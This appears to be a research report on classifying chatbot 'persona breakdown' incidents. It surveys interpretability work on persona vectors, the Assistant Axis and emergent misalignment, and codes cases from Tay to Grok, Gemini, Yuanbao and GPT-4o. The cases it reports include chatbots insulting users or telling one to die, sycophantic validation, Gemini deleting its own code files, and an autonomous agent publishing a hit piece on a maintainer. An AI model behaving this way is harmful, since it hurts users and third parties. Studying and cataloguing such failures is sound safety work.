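The current code is a defensible summary of the early coverage, which mostly described what the chatbot had posted. xAI's 12 July explanation appears in only one of the record's 34 headlines. If an editor accepts that explanation, "human" and "unintentional" fit better, because people released the update and apparently did not expect its effects. These codes would still leave out the users' contribution, because the entity field allows only one main cause.

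The intent behind Grok's "white genocide" replies is hard to classify. The AI Incident Database entry *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Inserted Content About South Africa and 'White Genocide'* has the codes "human" and "intentional". Somebody evidently meant to change Grok's answer on a political topic, but may not have expected Grok to raise the topic in replies about baseball.

The fields also separate chatbot episodes poorly. Eight of the ten records compared earlier have the code "AI, unintentional", including Tay, all three Sydney records and Gemini's loops. A researcher looking for faulty operator updates would have to read all eight. An editor should leave the MIT codes in place, label them as machine-assigned, and add the three origins to the entry's text or notes.

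### A sequence for deciding

1. **Separate the outputs.** Group replies that share a trigger and a period. Code each group before coding the episode as a whole.
2. **Look for an operator change.** Compare dated prompts, release notes and the times when the behaviour started and stopped. Check whether another product using the same model behaved normally. Enter "operator-induced" as "known" if good evidence connects a confirmed change to the behaviour, and as "potential" if the connection rests mainly on timing.
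3. **Read what the user and the thread supplied.** Decide whether the user requested a role, applied pressure or asked an ordinary question. Record other people's posts and search results as triggers. If part of the conversation is missing, mark the user's contribution "unknown".
4. **Consider an emergent origin last.** Use this code only if ordinary questions produced the shift and there is reasonable evidence against a relevant operator change. Repeated results from independent conversations strengthen it. Failure to find another cause is not enough.
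5. **Mark company statements as claims.** Write "xAI stated that an update caused the posts" and give the date. Add what evidence the company published and which outputs its explanation leaves out. An admission of fault deserves some weight, but the company still chooses which fault to admit.
6. **Enter every origin that has support.** Give each its own confidence level. Name one as the main cause only if a test or a clear difference in timing separates it from the others.
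7. **Otherwise enter "unknown".** List the missing item that could settle the question, such as the system prompt or the preceding messages, so that a later editor knows what to look for.

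## What laboratory research lets a coder say about mechanism

xAI's account of the July posts names three lines in a prompt, but it does not describe what those lines changed inside Grok. Researchers who have a model's parameters, also called its weights, can look for such changes, and some have found internal patterns that correspond to character. A tracker could use these patterns as mechanism labels, alongside the failure causes that GMF already lists. Whether an incident can ever supply enough evidence for such a label depends on how researchers obtain the patterns.

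### Character as a direction

As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Researchers call this list an activation and treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for cheerful replies lie consistently to one side of the points for gloomy ones, the direction from the gloomy points to the cheerful ones corresponds to cheerfulness.

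Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the search for directions of this kind. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs nothing more than a written description of the trait. *Persona Matters* (2026), which uses the method on seven traits relevant to teaching, gives the steps:

1. Write five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that encourage its opposite.
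2. Ask the model the same 20 questions under both sets.
3. Have another model score the replies, and discard any that score below 50 out of 100 for the intended trait or for coherence.
4. Average the activations over the remaining replies in each group, then subtract one average from the other.

The result is a persona vector:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation with its opposite).

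Researchers use the vector v mainly for monitoring and steering. In monitoring, they measure how far the model's activations lie along v while it writes. In steering, they add a multiple of v to the activations, which strengthens the trait, or subtract it, which weakens the trait. Steering gives better evidence that v affects behaviour, because monitoring shows only that the two are correlated.

Some traits are easier to monitor than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared persona-vector scores with system prompts that called for five levels of each trait. The scores generally rose with the prompted level, but the relationship was weak for hallucination.

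A small example shows what monitoring measures. All the numbers are invented, and a real activation has thousands of entries, not three. Suppose v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) is the direction of a chatbot's normal character, scaled to length 1. The activation is h₁ = (3, 1, 2) during an ordinary reply and h₂ = (1, 4, 0.5) during a strange one. To project an activation onto v, multiply the matching entries and add the results:

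h₁ · v = (3 × 0.6) + (1 × 0) + (2 × 0.8) = 3.4

h₂ · v = (1 × 0.6) + (4 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 1.0

The strange reply is further from the chatbot's normal character. But an activation of (1, −7, 0.5) would also give 1.0, since the middle entry doesn't count towards the projection. A low number therefore indicates that the model has moved away from its usual character, but it doesn't show which character replaced it.

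### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* uses the same kind of subtraction to find a direction for a model's whole default persona. The researchers tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, ranging from gamer and consultant to ghost and hive, and combined them with 240 questions to produce 1,200 replies per role. A judge model removed replies that did not express the role, and the researchers averaged the model's activations for the rest.

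They then looked for the main ways in which the roles differed. In all three models, the largest difference ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to sober ones such as reviewers and consultants. The model's default persona was near the sober extreme. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as

(mean default activation) − (mean activation across fully played roles).

Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to claim another identity. Qwen tended to invent a human life, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters. Under extreme steering, Llama and Gemma began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. An incident editor might therefore see strange characters that differ greatly between two products, even if the same kind of internal shift had occurred in both.

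The axis also moderately predicts harmful answers. The researchers asked a model to play a role in the first turn, then asked it a harmful question in the second. The correlation between the first turn's position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in a linear fit. The particular role also matters, as the paper's comparison of an angel and a demon showed.

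To test whether holding a model near its default persona would prevent harm, the researchers used a method called activation capping. It sets a minimum τ for the projection and corrects any activation that falls below it:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

If τ is 2.5 in the invented example, the ordinary reply needs no correction because its projection, 3.4, is above τ. The strange reply's projection is 1.5 below τ, so the method adds 1.5v. This changes the activation from (1, 4, 0.5) to (1.9, 4, 1.7) and raises the projection to 2.5. The middle entry is unchanged, so the method preserves any information it carries.

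The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of projections in their sample replies, which was close to the default persona's average. They applied this minimum to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. With the best settings, harmful responses to 1,100 prompts designed to change the model's persona fell by nearly 60 percent. Performance did not fall overall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

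With a 60 percent reduction, a model that complied with 80 percent of such prompts before capping would still comply with about 32 percent. The researchers also chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

The experiments most useful for incident work replayed whole conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was developing a new kind of mind and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers sent the same user messages with capping on, Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. A company could run this test on the conversation from a real incident if it still had the model.

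### Persona drift as a measured effect

"The Assistant Axis" measured drift in 100 simulated conversations for each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like support and the philosophy of AI. Three models simulated the user, in case one had an unusual style. The tested models stayed close to their default persona in coding and writing but moved well away from it in the other two. This happened with every combination of tested model and simulated user.

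The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, and it mattered more than the model's previous position. The message explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

Other researchers have measured drift without looking inside the model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. They attributed the drift to the model's attention to its system prompt weakening as the conversation grew. This mechanism differs from drift caused by the latest message, though the transcripts might look alike.

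Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied 57 real working sessions with coding assistants. They copied a session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect later measurements. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 for fully drifted to 3 for fully assistant-like, and the drift gap was

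Δ = (mean score after filler) − (mean score after the real session).

The main comparison used one session and 23 models, and the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. It often appeared at the first point measured and did not keep growing. Excerpts from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause was not the particular history of one conversation. The drift was mild by the standards of an incident tracker. In a typical drifted answer, the model named Python as a favourite language, whereas without drift it denied having preferences.

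This result seems to conflict with the finding that coding keeps a model near its default persona, but differences in method could explain this. The Assistant Axis study measured activations during the coding itself, in conversations of at most 15 turns. Ding and colleagues interrupted much longer sessions with personal questions, and they do not claim that an internal persona had changed.

Drift can make a chatbot more polite. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave three models sarcastic or cold personas and found that both personas softened over 100 turns. If an operator had intended the sarcasm, this softening would be a departure from the persona towards the model's default. An entry that mentions drift should therefore name the starting persona and the direction of the change, neither of which can be established from the length of the conversation alone.

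### Narrow training that changes general character

Drift happens while a model's parameters stay fixed. Training can also change a model's character, sometimes in ways that have little to do with the training material. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

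Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation into a few features from a set of, in this case, about 2.1 million. They compared the features before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these to see which affected its behaviour, and ended up with ten.

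Feature 10, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was the strongest of the ten. In ordinary documents it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models made such answers less frequent. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned these characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning strengthened them because they made bad advice more likely.

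The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the ordinary misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 percent of the data was bad for health advice and 75 percent for code. In a model trained on insecure code, another 35 steps of training on secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers.

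A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that had become less active. The feature whose activity fell most was normally strongest at the marker that begins an assistant's reply. When the researchers restored it, misaligned answers fell below 1 percent in every model they tested. Bad training therefore seems both to strengthen a hostile character and to weaken the default one. The second effect resembles a move along the Assistant Axis, but the post measured features in a different model and by a different method.

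Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could reproduce it easily and had copies of the model from before and after a short period of training. These advantages made a mechanism easier to find, and an incident editor normally has none of them.

### Replications and failures

At least one test outside OpenAI has supported the persona-feature account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-weight models. Bad training again strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features related to the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers in up to 62 percent of cases. A search of a million web documents for material linked to these features found recurring stories about villains and domination.

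Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced emergent misalignment, but cast doubt on how easily it can be reversed. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model from further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the effect disappeared once the lengths matched. Internal changes that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment did not consistently track the model's behaviour. Rao and colleagues mainly tested one model and one dataset, so their result does not overturn OpenAI's, but anyone repeating the OpenAI experiment should check for a similar difference in answer length.

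A hostile transcript also cannot show that a developer trained its chatbot on malicious material, because training on harmless data can produce bad behaviour too. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes misalignment in human terms, reports fine-tuning models on harmless but unusual preferences. After training on data about aesthetic taste, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88 percent) met the usual test for emergent misalignment. The rate was 4.52 percent after training on scatological preferences, and another study cited in the paper found 4.01 percent after training on insecure code.

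*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge model, the threshold and the choice of questions, and may reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour. Editors have similar difficulty distinguishing the two when a chatbot produces rambling or incoherent text.

A more basic objection is that researchers may not have found the one direction responsible for a trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, begin with a first-order approximation. Steering by an amount α changes the model's output scores by about

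αJv,

where J describes how sensitive those scores are to the activation. If another vector v₀ has no effect on the output, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv.

The directions v and v + v₀ therefore produce the same behaviour to this approximation, and there can be infinitely many choices of v₀.

In tests on Llama and Qwen models, researchers extracted vectors for five traits by two methods. The two vectors for each trait often pointed in quite different directions, yet steering with either gave similar results. In Llama, one pair of vectors for sentiment had a cosine similarity of −0.54, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. The similar steering results are less decisive than they appear, because two vectors with weak effects would also produce them. The algebra is still enough to show that successful steering does not prove a direction is unique.

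Some researchers already word their claims accordingly. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a direction modelled on the Assistant Axis only as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the persona's true direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that separately trained models develop similar misalignment directions, but that this similarity does not settle whether the same internal components are responsible.

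The results also depend on how a vector is extracted. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a vector for "evil" taken from character descriptions raised evilness scores by 21.5 points in dialogue but only 6.7 in narration. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure could not extract some traits, though a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes recovered them.

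*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the Assistant Axis procedure on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its English axis was almost identical to the published one (cosine similarity 0.964), but for the other 30 languages, similarity to English ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. In all 30, the default persona fell below the minimum that the original researchers had set from English text. A monitor set up in English could therefore flag a chatbot's normal behaviour in Swahili as a departure from its persona. Some of Grok's July posts concerned Polish and Turkish politicians, and any written in Polish or Turkish would need a baseline in that language.

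### From the laboratory to an incident record

All the internal measurements described above require access to the weights. Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI could have made them for Bing and Grok, but the published explanations include none. An outsider can send the same messages to an open-weight model and measure its activations. The results may suggest what happened in the commercial product but cannot establish it. The tested models differed enough that even their substitute characters varied.

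Several mechanisms can produce the same transcript. Suppose a chatbot becomes hostile late in a conversation. The user's recent messages may have moved it away from its default persona, or the system prompt may have stopped influencing its replies. Earlier fine-tuning may also have strengthened a hostile character that the conversation then brought out. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can have the effect of adding a constant vector to the model's activations, which is also what steering does. In that case, a fine-tuned model and a steered one could write the same text.

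An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for GMF's confidence terms. Suppose exactly one of three mechanisms was responsible, and all three were equally likely beforehand. If they would produce a transcript like this one 30, 30 and 20 percent of the time, then reading it changes their probabilities to 37.5, 37.5 and 25 percent. GMF defines "potential" as "probably", and none of the three is more likely than not, so none qualifies as "potential", however well it fits the story.

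The grades below adapt GMF's terms to claims about a model's internals. They are a proposal, and no tracker has adopted them.

| Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| Measurements from the same model version, on the incident's own conversation, show the internal change. Reversing it restores normal replies, and a control intervention does not. The data are open to checking. | Known |
| Measurements from the same version show the change, but nobody has tested the effect of reversing it, or the developer reports a successful test without publishing the data. | Potential |
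| The transcript resembles a laboratory result, another model behaves similarly, or the chatbot offers its own explanation. | Unknown |

The control intervention matters because a strong enough change to any activation can disrupt a reply. The "known" grade covers the effect of the measured change, not the claim that researchers have found a unique direction. An entry should name the measurement, such as "low projection on an English Assistant Axis", before adding an interpretation such as "toxic persona".

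An editor can put the passage that reports the measurement in GMF's snippet field, and the model version, language and method in its discussion field. The editor can also enter more than one mechanism. In the first batch of GMF annotations, Pittaras and McGregor recorded an average of 3.78 technical failure causes per incident and noted that outsiders seldom know the exact causes.

Persona drift and the effects of a system prompt can be studied with less access to the model than claims about activations require. A full transcript can show drift as a change in behaviour, and anyone who can run the same model with an altered system prompt can test the prompt's effect. Editors should grade claims about these two mechanisms separately from claims about activations.

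| Candidate mechanism | Sydney | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift during a conversation | Potential for Roose's conversation, unknown for the others | Unknown |
| Changed instructions | Unknown | Known for the update, potential for the three lines |
| Shift along an Assistant-type direction | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hostile persona strengthened by fine-tuning | Unknown | Unknown |

Roose's conversation is the best candidate for drift among the Bing episodes. It was long, the strange behaviour developed as it went on, and he asked about the chatbot's inner nature, as did the questions that moved the laboratory models away from their default personas. Without a comparison of early and late replies, a coder can grade drift only as "potential". Drift poorly explains the early threat to von Hagen, or the quarrel over the date, which began with the kind of practical question that kept the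 laboratory models in character.

If Microsoft or OpenAI still has the Bing model, the company could replay Roose's messages while holding the model's activations near their normal range. If the model then no longer declared its love, and a similar intervention on an unrelated direction made no difference, a coder could change the entry for an internal shift from "unknown" to "known" once the data were published.

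xAI's test of removing lines from Grok's prompt is evidence about the instructions but not about how they affected the model's activations. Emergent misalignment in the strict sense requires fine-tuning, but in its July statement xAI blamed a code update that it described as independent of the underlying language model. A prompt could still have activated a hostile character already present in the model. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's toxic persona feature responded strongly to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, and that three of its sarcasm features responded to instructions to be a sarcastic assistant. The instruction not to fear offending people might have worked similarly in Grok. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and xAI could test it, but evidence from GPT-4o does not justify a "potential" label for another company's model.

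Trackers can also record a mechanism when there has been no incident. The OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025) classifies OpenAI's research as a hazard and lists psychological and reputational harm types, although it states that no harm had occurred. A researcher counting persona breakdowns should leave this record out because it describes a laboratory result rather than a chatbot that failed in use.

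## Hard cases from Tay to Gemini's self-deprecating loops

The decision rule requires that a chatbot depart from its intended persona, persist in doing so, and not have been asked to. It must also either present a different self or show behaviour that spreads. The rule separated Sydney from Bing's factual errors fairly easily, but coders could reasonably disagree about the episodes below, either because the intended persona is hard to determine or because the change in output only partly fits the criteria.

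### Tay, March 2016

According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Microsoft designed Tay to sound like a young, good-natured American woman. Its Twitter tagline, quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database's *TayBot* record, included the phrase "zero chill". Microsoft programmed Tay to learn from the people it talked to, and within hours it was posting racist and sexist tweets.

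Some of Tay's offensive tweets were copied from users, who could ask it to repeat what they had written, but The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) describes other offensive replies as "organic". Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not disclose what the vulnerability was. It deleted as many as 96,000 tweets, though that figure does not show how many were offensive.

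Tay's departure from its persona counts as "known". One could argue that Tay had no stable persona to break, since Microsoft built it to pick up its users' way of talking and some of those users were racist. But Microsoft left only part of the character open. It presumably expected Tay's slang and favourite topics to change, but it had also chosen a good-natured manner, and praise for Hitler does not fit any version of that.

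A tweet that Tay repeated on command fails the no-request criterion. For the other tweets, an editor has to decide whose request counts. Suppose one group taught Tay an insult in the morning, and that evening Tay used it on someone who had asked about the weather. The group wanted the insult, but the recipient had not asked for it. The criterion should apply to the conversation in which the output appears, so the insult meets it. The morning's teaching belongs under origin, as user-elicited.

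On that reading, Tay's own offensive tweets count as a persona breakdown at the "potential" level, while those it repeated from users are user-elicited toxic content. An editor needs both the deleted tweets and the messages they answered to separate the two groups, so the grade cannot go higher without them. The Guardian reported that Tay later returned briefly and tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. An editor should judge that tweet separately, since it is much closer to the "zero chill" character Microsoft had advertised.

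### One hostile reply or several

#### Gemini's "Please die", November 2024

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about ageing adults when it sent him a ten-sentence message. It called him "a waste of time and resources" and "a stain on the universe", then asked him to die. He told CBS News that the message had scared him for more than a day (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*). Google called the reply "non-sensical" and said it had violated the company's policies.

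"Non-sensical" describes the message poorly, because every sentence is grammatical and addressed to one reader. That consistency is also the main reason to call the message a persona breakdown. A coder who counted sentences would find plenty of persistence, but the rule is to count replies, because a hostile opening makes the rest of a reply likely to be hostile too. Ten hostile sentences in one reply are therefore much weaker evidence than ten hostile replies to different questions.

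Counting replies has a drawback here. A user whose chatbot has just told him to die may well close the window, and the lack of a second hostile reply then shows little about what the chatbot would have written next. The AI Incident Database's *Google's Gemini Allegedly Generates Threatening Response in Routine Query* links to the shared conversation on Google's site, so an editor can check whether a normal answer follows.

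The link also makes it unlikely that Reddy altered the text, which was one theory on Reddit. It does not rule out a hidden instruction earlier in the conversation. Reddy denies provoking the reply, and Google did not answer CBS News' questions about whether users can manipulate Gemini into writing something similar.

The verdict is "no persona breakdown", at the "potential" level, with the origin unknown. Toxic content is the right label for the message Reddy received. There would be good reason to reopen the entry if a second user had separate evidence of a similar message from the same version of Gemini.

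#### Tencent's Yuanbao, January and February 2026

Yuanbao is the chatbot that the Chinese company Tencent builds into its messaging app WeChat. On 2 January 2026 a user called Jianghan posted screenshots on the social network RedNote of a conversation with Yuanbao. Jianghan had asked the chatbot to repair an emoji feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks. Yuanbao called the request "stupid" and told the user to "get lost", according to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). In a longer reply, translated by EyeShenzhen (2026), it accused the user of wasting other people's time every day.

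Tencent checked its logs and reported that the user had done nothing to trigger the replies and that no employee had written them. This report is more credible because Tencent could have blamed the user, as Microsoft blamed users for Tay and Musk blamed them for Grok. Together with the user's screenshots of the conversation, it is enough to grade "no request" as "known".

Persistence is less certain. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) mentions screenshots and recordings shared by multiple users. Either Yuanbao insulted several people or several people shared the same material. Business Insider found copies circulating after the original post had disappeared, and the AI Incident Database's *Tencent's WeChat-Integrated Yuanbao Chatbot Reportedly Insulted User During Coding Debug Request* names only one individual victim, Jianghan. Jianghan's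 conversation seems to contain more than one hostile reply, so "potential" is a fair description of the persistence.

A different self is also rated "potential", because the complaint about wasted time sounds like it comes from a fed-up colleague. The January episode therefore counts as a "potential" persona breakdown.

Yuanbao's insults most likely have an emergent origin. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day and that there had been no earlier reports of insulting replies. A faulty instruction sent to all of them would probably have produced far more complaints. But Tencent's denial of "human intervention" appears to mean that nobody typed the insults. A recent update could still have caused them, so the emergent code is also only "potential".

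About six weeks later, on Chinese New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image and then requested several changes. The final version had an obscene insult about his mother where the greeting should have been. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports that Tencent blamed abnormal outputs during multi-turn interactions.

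The two episodes are hard to treat as one incident because, after the first, Tencent promised to optimise the model, and an insult inside an image differs from a chatbot berating its user. Treated as one, they would meet the persistence criterion because they involved two users, and the spread criterion because they involved two unrelated tasks. Recurrence across users should count only when the outputs come from the same version of the model, or at least when the operator has announced no relevant change between them.

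The OECD lists *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026) separately from *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026). An editor should also keep the two records separate, but link them. On its own, the February image is a single harmful output of unknown origin.

### Changes without hostility

#### ChatGPT's gibberish, February 2024

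On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering with invented words and unfinished sentences, as Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) describes. The timeline in OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) covers 7 hours and 34 minutes, from the first notice to the all-clear.

OpenAI traced the fault to an optimisation it had introduced that day. The inference kernels, the small programs that run the model's calculations on graphics processors, gave incorrect results on some hardware configurations. A language model handles words as numbers, and the bug made ChatGPT choose slightly wrong numbers.

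The software that runs the model is another place for a coder to look for causes. It can go wrong while the model's parameters, the system prompt and the user's question all stay the same. A coder who checked only those three might enter "emergent", but the correct entries are "operator-induced" and "known".

ChatGPT's gibberish was not a persona breakdown, and that verdict is "known". The definition includes a "disordered" persona, and ChatGPT had certainly lost its usual orderly manner, but a disordered persona still needs a recognisable speaker with some attitude or way of treating the user. Random words provide neither. The gibberish persisted, spread across subjects and came without a request, so it meets the same three criteria as Bing's factual errors and, like them, fails on departure. If one of the replies contained a coherent, hostile passage, an editor would need to judge it separately.

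#### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The model's replies stayed fluent and friendly, but it began to flatter people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the effect, and the next day they began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

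Unlike Microsoft with Bing, OpenAI had set out to change its chatbot's character. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the update was meant to improve the "default personality" and that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be supportive. On this view, OpenAI got too much of a quality it wanted. The company had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the earlier version may have flattered people too.

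The argument for the label is that OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers also felt before the launch that the model was "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because its formal tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

Those users liked the replies, but that does not mean they had requested flattery. The same is true of users who gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had started using as a reward in training. As with Tay, users collectively influenced the model, but someone who later asked it for advice on a business plan had not asked for praise.

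The episode counts as a persona breakdown at the "potential" level. It clearly meets the persistence, no-request and spread criteria, but OpenAI did not publish how often the model flattered people before and after the update, so the size of the change is uncertain. Comparing both versions' answers to the same questions could raise the grade.

The operator-induced code is "known". An editor should name the whole update as the cause, not just the ratings, because OpenAI initially assessed that several changes may have caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial alone.

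#### ChatGPT's goblins, 2025 to 2026

A smaller change shows where the departure criterion stops. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. A reward designed to encourage Nerdy's playful style had favoured metaphors about creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were far higher than in the rest of ChatGPT:

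(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78 times.

During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy prompt. One persona's mannerism had therefore spread to others, which is the best reason to consider labelling this a persona incident. Users had also complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI eventually told its coding agent, Codex, not to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*.

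The goblin references were a verbal tic, not a persona breakdown, because repeating a favourite word, however often, does not change a chatbot's attitudes or how it treats the user. OpenAI's comparison of training outputs with and without creature words is good enough evidence to grade both this verdict and the operator-induced origin as "known".

### Gemini's self-deprecating loops, June to August 2025

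In June 2025, X user Duncan Haldane shared a conversation in which Gemini had failed to solve a coding problem. Gemini called the code cursed and itself a fool, wrote that it could "no longer be trusted", and then deleted the code files it had created, as Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* reports.

The following month, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family and its species in a reply to a Reddit user. The list went on to include the planet, the universe and "all possible and impossible universes", and the reply ended up repeating "I am a disgrace". Android Authority describes a similar reply to a second Reddit user, who had asked Gemini to merge some old files. On 7 August Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug".

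His explanation is a serious argument against the persona label. After writing several sentences that begin "I am a disgrace to", a model is very likely to write another, and the growing list of things disgraced looks like this kind of loop. A model that kept repeating one line of a recipe could have the same fault, and nobody would say its character had changed.

A loop explains the repetition better than it explains the self-deprecation. In Haldane's example, the model wrote coherent sentences that differed from one another, then deleted the files. "A disgrace to my family" also implies a life that the intended persona does not have, so the different-self criterion is "known". PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* suggests that the model had learned from programmers who despaired online, which is plausible but untested. "Bug" is a claim about mechanism,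 so it is compatible with the persona label.

Digital Watch's *Google works to curb Gemini's endless self-criticism* cites an Ars Technica report that the problem affected less than 1 percent of Gemini's traffic. Even a low rate can produce many cases, since 0.5 percent of a million interactions is 5,000. The figure is also for the looping bug as a whole, which may have included loops with no self-criticism.

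The Gemini case only potentially meets the criterion that users did not request the behaviour, because the New York Post's *Google Gemini Glitch Makes chatbot Call Itself a Failure* (2025) quotes Gemini's replies but only describes what the users had asked for. It also reports that the July user wanted help building a computer, while PC Gamer describes repeated attempts to fix a coding project. An editor should check the original Reddit post, partly because the assessment of how widely the behaviour spread depends on whether it appeared outside coding.

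On this evidence, the loops are a persona breakdown at the "potential" level. Their origin is unknown, and a looping bug could be in the model itself or, as with ChatGPT's gibberish, in the software that runs it. An account of what Google changed to stop the loops would probably show where the bug was.

### MJ Rathbun, February 2026

"MJ Rathbun" was an AI agent that could use tools, including its own GitHub account. It ran on OpenClaw, software for operating such agents. The agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026). The 1,100-word post accused Shambaugh of bias and "gatekeeping".

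The agent's operator, an anonymous private individual, later published its persona file, SOUL.md. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and not stand down. An angry article about someone who had rejected its code is a fairly natural result of such instructions. If the operator wrote those lines, the agent was largely in character, so the episode was not a persona breakdown, although the harm to Shambaugh was the same.

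Two other parts of the file complicate this. Its "only real rule" began "Don't be an asshole", which the post arguably broke. The file also invited the agent to update it as the agent learned who it was. If the agent added the line about not standing down, the operator may have intended a milder character, which the agent departed from when it edited the file, before it published the blog post.

In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considers both possibilities and asks to see the file's history. The operator has since claimed that he neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, and Shambaugh believes him. That supports grading "no request" as "potential", but it does not show who wrote the file's aggressive lines.

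Persistence also has to be judged differently for agents. Shambaugh analysed the GitHub activity and found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. This is good evidence that the agent was autonomous, but not that it was hostile for 59 hours. An editor should count separate hostile actions, such as publishing the post and then linking to it from the closed proposal. Both actions belonged to one dispute, so persistence is rated "potential".

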